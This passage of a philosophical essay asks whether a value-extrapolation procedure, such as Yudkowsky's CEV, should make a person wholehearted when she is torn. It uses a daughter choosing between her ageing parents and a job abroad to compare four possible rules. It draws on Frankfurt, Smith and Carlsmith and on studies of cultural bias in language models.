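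The discount on conflicted wishes is therefore a more likely source of cultural bias than any pressure to be of one mind. Suppose people in one country more often regard both sides of a question as their own. Nobody would change them, but their wishes would count for less than those of people elsewhere who had taken a side. Researchers have not measured divided wills directly, so no one knows whether such a country exists. Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky also says the rules about weight may belong to an arrangement that humanity chooses afterward, not to the starting procedure.

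The search for agreement could still favour unity indirectly. If the procedure finds no coherence at first, Yudkowsky would let the designers try a few other versions that change how far they extrapolate and the order of the steps. He adds safeguards, including a final human judge. But a commenter on the forum post *CEV* argues that coherence becomes harder to find the further one extrapolates, because people differ so much in who they wish to be. The commenter would rather find the wishes people share now and extrapolate those. Something similar may be true of Hana. She has no trouble deciding how to treat her parents this week, and her two wishes conflict only when she asks what sort of person to become.

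### A fully rational person's desires

The philosopher Michael Smith comes closer to requiring unity. In *Ethics and the A Priori*, he takes up Bernard Williams's idea that a person's reasons for acting depend on her idealized desires. Hills gives an example in *Why Prefer a System of Desires*. On Williams's view, someone who doesn't want to donate to charity, and could not come to want to by deliberating, has no reason to donate.

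In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith argued that what a person has reason to do is what she would want if she were fully rational. A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs, no false ones, and a set of desires that is as coherent and unified as possible. She forms this set by looking for general desires that would explain and justify her particular ones and giving up particular desires that don't fit. For example, Hana phones her mother every evening, drives her father to the clinic and keeps Sundays free. A general desire to look after the people who raised her would make sense of all three.

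But she also studies at night, envies a colleague's projects and can't stop thinking about the job. A general desire to use her abilities would make sense of all three. The method gives her two well-organized groups of desires and no way to choose between them. It could even strengthen her conflict, since each wish now has others supporting it.

Smith's condition differs slightly from wholeheartedness. A coherent set of desires can include two that can't both be satisfied, if the person ranks them, as Frankfurt's concert-goer does. Strict ambivalence would be much harder to include, because someone who sides equally with both desires has not ranked them. A fully rational Hana would presumably know which desire ranked higher, or else regard them as equally good and be content to toss a coin.

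Smith applied the condition to everybody, and he thought that fully rational people would agree about what to do in any given circumstances. If so, a fully rational Hana would want the same thing in Osaka as in Chicago, unless the difference between the cities changed her circumstances. *Motivational Internalism and the Second-Order Desire Explanation*, a contribution to the debate about Smith, defends a related claim. On this account, rationality requires a certain desire about one's own desires because that desire makes a person's desires more unified and coherent, so wanting unity would not be a matter of taste.

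However, Smith doesn't think that anyone must turn Hana into her fully rational self. In "Internal Reasons" (1995), which captures much of his position according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he treats the fully rational self as an adviser instead of an example to copy. A furious squash player who has just lost might hit the winner with his racket if he went over to shake hands. If he were calm, he would shake the winner's hand, but his calm self would advise his furious self to leave the court. Similarly, a decided Hana might advise the undecided one to ask for a six-month trial and keep her room at her parents' house.

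Copp (1997), in *Belief, reason, and motivation*, rejects the starting point that people have reason to do what they would want if fully rational. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions the role of coherence, asking why it should have the power to eliminate a person's other values instead of being one value among them. Contradictory beliefs can't all be true, but desires are not true or false, so incompatibility alone gives Hana no reason to drop one of hers. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, now rejects his book's account of how people can criticize intrinsic desires, meaning desires for things for their own sake, and looks for a better account in the nature of agency.

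Nobody seems to have proposed wholeheartedness by name as a condition on extrapolated values. Yudkowsky doesn't mention it, and Smith requires coherence, which a person can have without endorsing her desires in Frankfurt's sense. Frankfurt describes what it is to be of one mind and doesn't discuss which wishes others should act on. The worry that extrapolation would impose wholeheartedness is therefore about what a designer might build or how someone might interpret coherence.

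### One standpoint on many lives

Idealizing theories often rely on information to settle conflicts. Rosati's *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) examines the hope that a person could judge her possible lives from a "birds-eye point of view", knowing what it would be like to live each one. Norlin (1995), reviewing the article, calls the fully informed self the person's "Ideal Advisor".

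Probably no one could occupy this standpoint. After twenty years at home, Hana might notice small kindnesses between neighbours that she would have missed at thirty-five, but after twenty years away she might find the same town stifling. An adviser who had lived both lives would still have a particular temperament, and it would affect which life moved her more. The conflict that the information was supposed to settle might then reappear in the adviser.

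The experience of living some lives also depends on not knowing about others. The philosopher David Sobel gives the example of an Amish person who has known only Amish life. An adviser who remembered many other lives could not experience an Amish life as this person does. A designer might have the adviser live each life separately and wipe her memory in between. But to compare the lives she would have to remember them all at once, which brings back the same problem.

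According to Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Rosati also objects that full-information theories identify a person with her current motives, although she may have personal ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are part of her motives, so the theories can include them. Yudkowsky's clause about the people we wish we were also covers ideals. Including ideals does not help Hana much, though, because hers conflict with each other.

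Carlsmith adds that equally good ways of informing a person may lead her to different values, depending on what she learns first. Hana might form different firm convictions depending on whom she spoke to first, a retired engineer or a woman who nursed her parents. If nothing beyond her own attitudes makes one of these convictions right, the procedure has no correct answer to find. Carlsmith concludes that people partly create their values by choosing, as well as discovering them. If he is right, a system that knew everything about Hana might still be unable to identify her values, because she has not yet decided on them.

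### Four rules for one daughter

Yudkowsky thinks humanity's volition should choose a few general rules instead of managing individual lives, so his AI would probably not answer Hana's letter for her. But a procedure that combines people's volitions still needs a way to represent a person like her. Her case is easier to follow if we imagine a system that predicts her well and can act on her behalf.

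Her parents are in their seventies and in fair health. The offer is for work she has wanted since she was a student, and it lapses in a month. She sincerely wants to be devoted to her parents, and just as sincerely wants to leave and do her own work. The system could follow one of four rules:

- Always settle: it predicts what Hana would want if she were wholehearted, and acts on that.
- Settle on request: it does the same, but only if Hana wishes to be of one mind.
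- Act on the overlap: it keeps both ideals and acts only where they agree.
- Take turns: it balances the ideals over the years.

### Always settle

This rule doesn't tell the system whether Hana should take the job. She would satisfy it by staying wholeheartedly or by leaving wholeheartedly, so the designers need a way to choose between the two. They could go by her stronger desire, but which desire is stronger may depend on whether her mother phoned that morning. They could look for the wholehearted version of Hana who differs least from the real one, but there is no agreed way to measure that difference. Or they could rely on their own values. A Confucian teacher would probably favour her parents, and many American career advisers would favour the job. A particular culture's values could therefore influence the outcome twice, through the demand for unity and through the choice of a side.

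The rule assumes either that Hana has already taken a side without knowing it or that she would be better off taking one. Frankfurt's arguments give some support to the second assumption, but not to letting a system choose a side for her, since he thinks people become wholehearted partly by learning more about what they love.

The rule is easiest to defend when a person is exhausted and would be relieved if somebody settled the question. But a friend who could settle it would normally ask her first. Yudkowsky himself says that in everyday life people shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily accept.

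### Act on the overlap

Acting where Hana's ideals overlap applies Yudkowsky's idea of coherence to a single person. She wants her parents to have a good doctor nearby, both as a devoted daughter and as an engineer who may soon leave. Both ideals also give her reason to turn down a dull job abroad, repair her parents' stairs, and ask the employer for another month. The system could help with all of these without deciding whether she should go.

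The ideals disagree about the offer itself, so the system does nothing, the offer lapses and Hana stays at home. In effect the rule favours her parents, but only because of how the employer set up the choice. If she had already signed a contract and had a month to withdraw, the same inaction would have sent her to the city.

The rule treats ideals as if they were separate people with fixed opinions, but Hana's may be connected. She may want the work partly because her father gave up his own career for her schooling, and her idea of devotion may include making good use of that schooling. A system that kept the two ideals apart would miss this connection, which could help her decide more than anything else.

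### Take turns

A system that balanced the ideals over time might advise Hana to spend three years in the city and the next three at home. Many families arrange their lives this way, and she would not have to disown either wish. The system would have to consider her life as a whole, so that it could make up later for a wish it neglected this year. It would also need to decide how much of her life to give to each wish.

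Giving both ideals the same number of years may not do them equal justice, because some of what Hana cares about is available only at certain times. Suppose her father has five years to live. If she spends the first three in the city, he has her company for only two, and she misses the years when he could still go walking with her. If she spends the first three at home, the offer will be gone.

Hana may also change before the timetable ends, and after two years in the city she may no longer want to come home, or may want to come home at once. If the system keeps to the plan, it acts on a conflict she no longer has. If it revises the plan whenever she changes her mind, the life she tries first gets a large advantage, because people grow attached to the lives they are leading.

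### Settle on request

The rule that leaves the matter to Hana looks neutral, because the system helps people who want to resolve their conflict and doesn't impose unity on those who are at ease with it. Of the four rules, it is also the closest to Yudkowsky's clause about the people we wish we were.

Value extrapolation works well in simple cases. If Hana says, "I wish I could stop wanting to leave," the system can predict what she would choose if she got that wish. It works less well if she wants to be of one mind but doesn't care which side she ends up on, because her wish doesn't indicate which choice the system should make. The system then faces the same difficulty as under the rule that always settles.

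Now suppose that she is ambivalent about being torn. On Monday, after lying awake, she longs to know what she wants. On Sunday, after lunch with her parents, she thinks that a daughter who could leave without being torn would love them less. She regards both attitudes as her own, so the system has two conflicting wishes about being torn where it needs one.

If value extrapolation uses Hana's latest wish, the result depends on the day it is done, and if it uses her stronger wish, the result may depend on how tired she is. It could use the wish she sides with, but she may be divided about that as well. Frankfurt ends this regress at an attitude the person is satisfied with, but Hana is not satisfied with either of hers. She isn't wholehearted about her ambivalence either, since half the time she wants to be rid of it.

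The system could instead ask what an improved Hana would wish. Yudkowsky warns that this can be circular. He says we can't find out what a quality such as wisdom is by asking how people would define it if they had more of it, but we can ask how they would define it if they knew more and thought faster. Similarly, the system may not ask what Hana would think about being torn if she were more decided, but it may ask what she would think if she knew more, as long as it leaves her decisiveness unchanged. That is a fair question, but a better-informed Hana might still give one answer on Monday and another on Sunday.

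Checking whether she approved afterwards wouldn't help either. Carlsmith points out that many procedures can produce a person who is glad to have gone through them. Hana would be glad that the system had settled her conflict if she ended up decided, and glad that it hadn't if she had grown comfortable with being torn.

Carlsmith also asks why wishes about desires should have authority over the desires themselves. Philosophers often discuss Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to turn in his friend Jim, a runaway slave. When he can't bring himself to do it, he blames his wickedness. If an idealizing system made Huck more like the person he thought he should be, he would betray Jim. His affection is better than his ideal, which he learned from a slaveholding society. Hana's wish to be decided could similarly come from people who treat indecision as a weakness, and her wish to remain torn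 could come from relatives who would feel hurt if she left easily.

A designer could tell the system to leave Hana as she is whenever her wishes about being torn conflict. This is the best repair, because the system can ask her again next month. If it acts on the predicted choice of a decided Hana, it may sell her flat or give away the job, which is harder to undo. But the rule is then no longer neutral, because it favours being torn over being decided when she has no settled view. And if the offer lapses while the system waits, she stays at home, as she does when it acts only on the overlap.

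### Whether asking is neutral between cultures

The rule depends on reflective endorsement, which means stepping back from one's desires and approving or rejecting them. This may be a habit that some cultures teach more than others. The system asks Hana on her own what she wishes she were like. That question is natural for someone who sees herself as a separate individual, but someone who sees herself mainly through her relationships might think it odd, or even disloyal, to answer before talking to her parents. If the system lets her parents join the conversation, their interest in the outcome will affect her answer, but if it leaves them out, it has already treated the decision as hers alone.

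How she answers questions matters too. A person who sees some truth in most statements may agree both that she would like to make up her mind and that she would like to keep it open. The system could interpret this as confusion, a habit of agreeing, or a precise description of how she feels. Researchers who use questionnaires have the same problem, but unlike them, the system makes decisions for the person based on its interpretation.

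There is also evidence that reflective endorsement is not foreign to East Asia. Chinese and Korean students, like American ones, did better with goals they endorsed, and the Confucian ideal of *cheng* calls for self-examination. But a Confucian teacher would not let Hana's endorsement settle the matter, so the reflection the rule asks for is less foreign than the authority it gives to the result.

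A system might also predict Hana's answer from text instead of asking her, and the text may reflect one culture's view of the self. *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025) found that GPT, OpenAI's language model, and ERNIE, a Chinese model, gave more interdependent and holistic answers in Chinese and more independent and analytic ones in English. Lu told MIT Sloan (2025) that the findings suggest "generative AI is not culturally neutral". *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs* (Sun and Wang, 2025) tested eight models with 30 to 60 items per language in each main experiment and found that the language of the prompt had little or no consistent effect. Sun and Wang had to write their own items because Lu and colleagues had not released theirs. In one experiment, they also told the models to answer as an average Chinese person in both languages, which could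 have hidden a difference. Even if Sun and Wang are right, a model that answers alike in both languages can still favor one culture. GPT-5 and two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek give survey answers close to those of Americans, not those of people in China, even when the prompts are in Chinese. A system built on such a model might predict that Hana wants to be decided because most of the English-language advice in its training data treats indecision as a problem.

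### Whether some procedure is unavoidable

Defenders of settling a conflict only on request can accept much of this and reply that any system acting for Hana needs some procedure. If the system does nothing, the matter is settled by default when the employer's deadline passes. If it takes her at her word, it treats whatever she said last as authoritative. Yudkowsky grants that designers influence the future even if they base an AI on all of humanity, because handing the decision to humanity is still a decision. Defenders can argue that requiring a request is the best rule available because it imposes least.

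Yudkowsky's own test of fairness supports the reply. He asks what advice he would give to terrorists who were building a powerful AI and sincerely wanted not to ruin the future, then tries to follow that advice. If a follower of Frankfurt, an admirer of ambivalence and a Confucian teacher each had to advise a designer whose views they didn't know, the first would want the system to settle every conflict, the second would want it to settle none, and the third would want it to settle them in favour of what is right. Each would be alarmed to learn that one of the others was the designer, but all three could accept a system that settles a conflict only when the person asks.

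But they accept it as a truce. The teacher still thinks Hana's wishes are the wrong authority, and the follower of Frankfurt still thinks the system leaves some people worse off than they need to be. Whether the rule imposes least also depends on what counts as an imposition. If only unrequested changes count, it imposes very little. But a woman whose family has always made such decisions together might say the system imposed on her by asking her to answer alone.

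The designers could answer part of this objection by asking Hana how she wants to decide as well as what she wants. Yudkowsky's clause about extrapolating people as they wish to be extrapolated allows for this. She might choose to decide alone, with her parents, or after a month away from everyone. The system could ask her on several days and in each language she uses. If she were still undecided, it could ask the employer for more time.

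If the employer refuses, Hana will have to accept or decline while she is still torn. The system can carry out her decision without concluding that she has become wholehearted. If she goes, it should not cancel the Sunday calls on the grounds that she has chosen her work.
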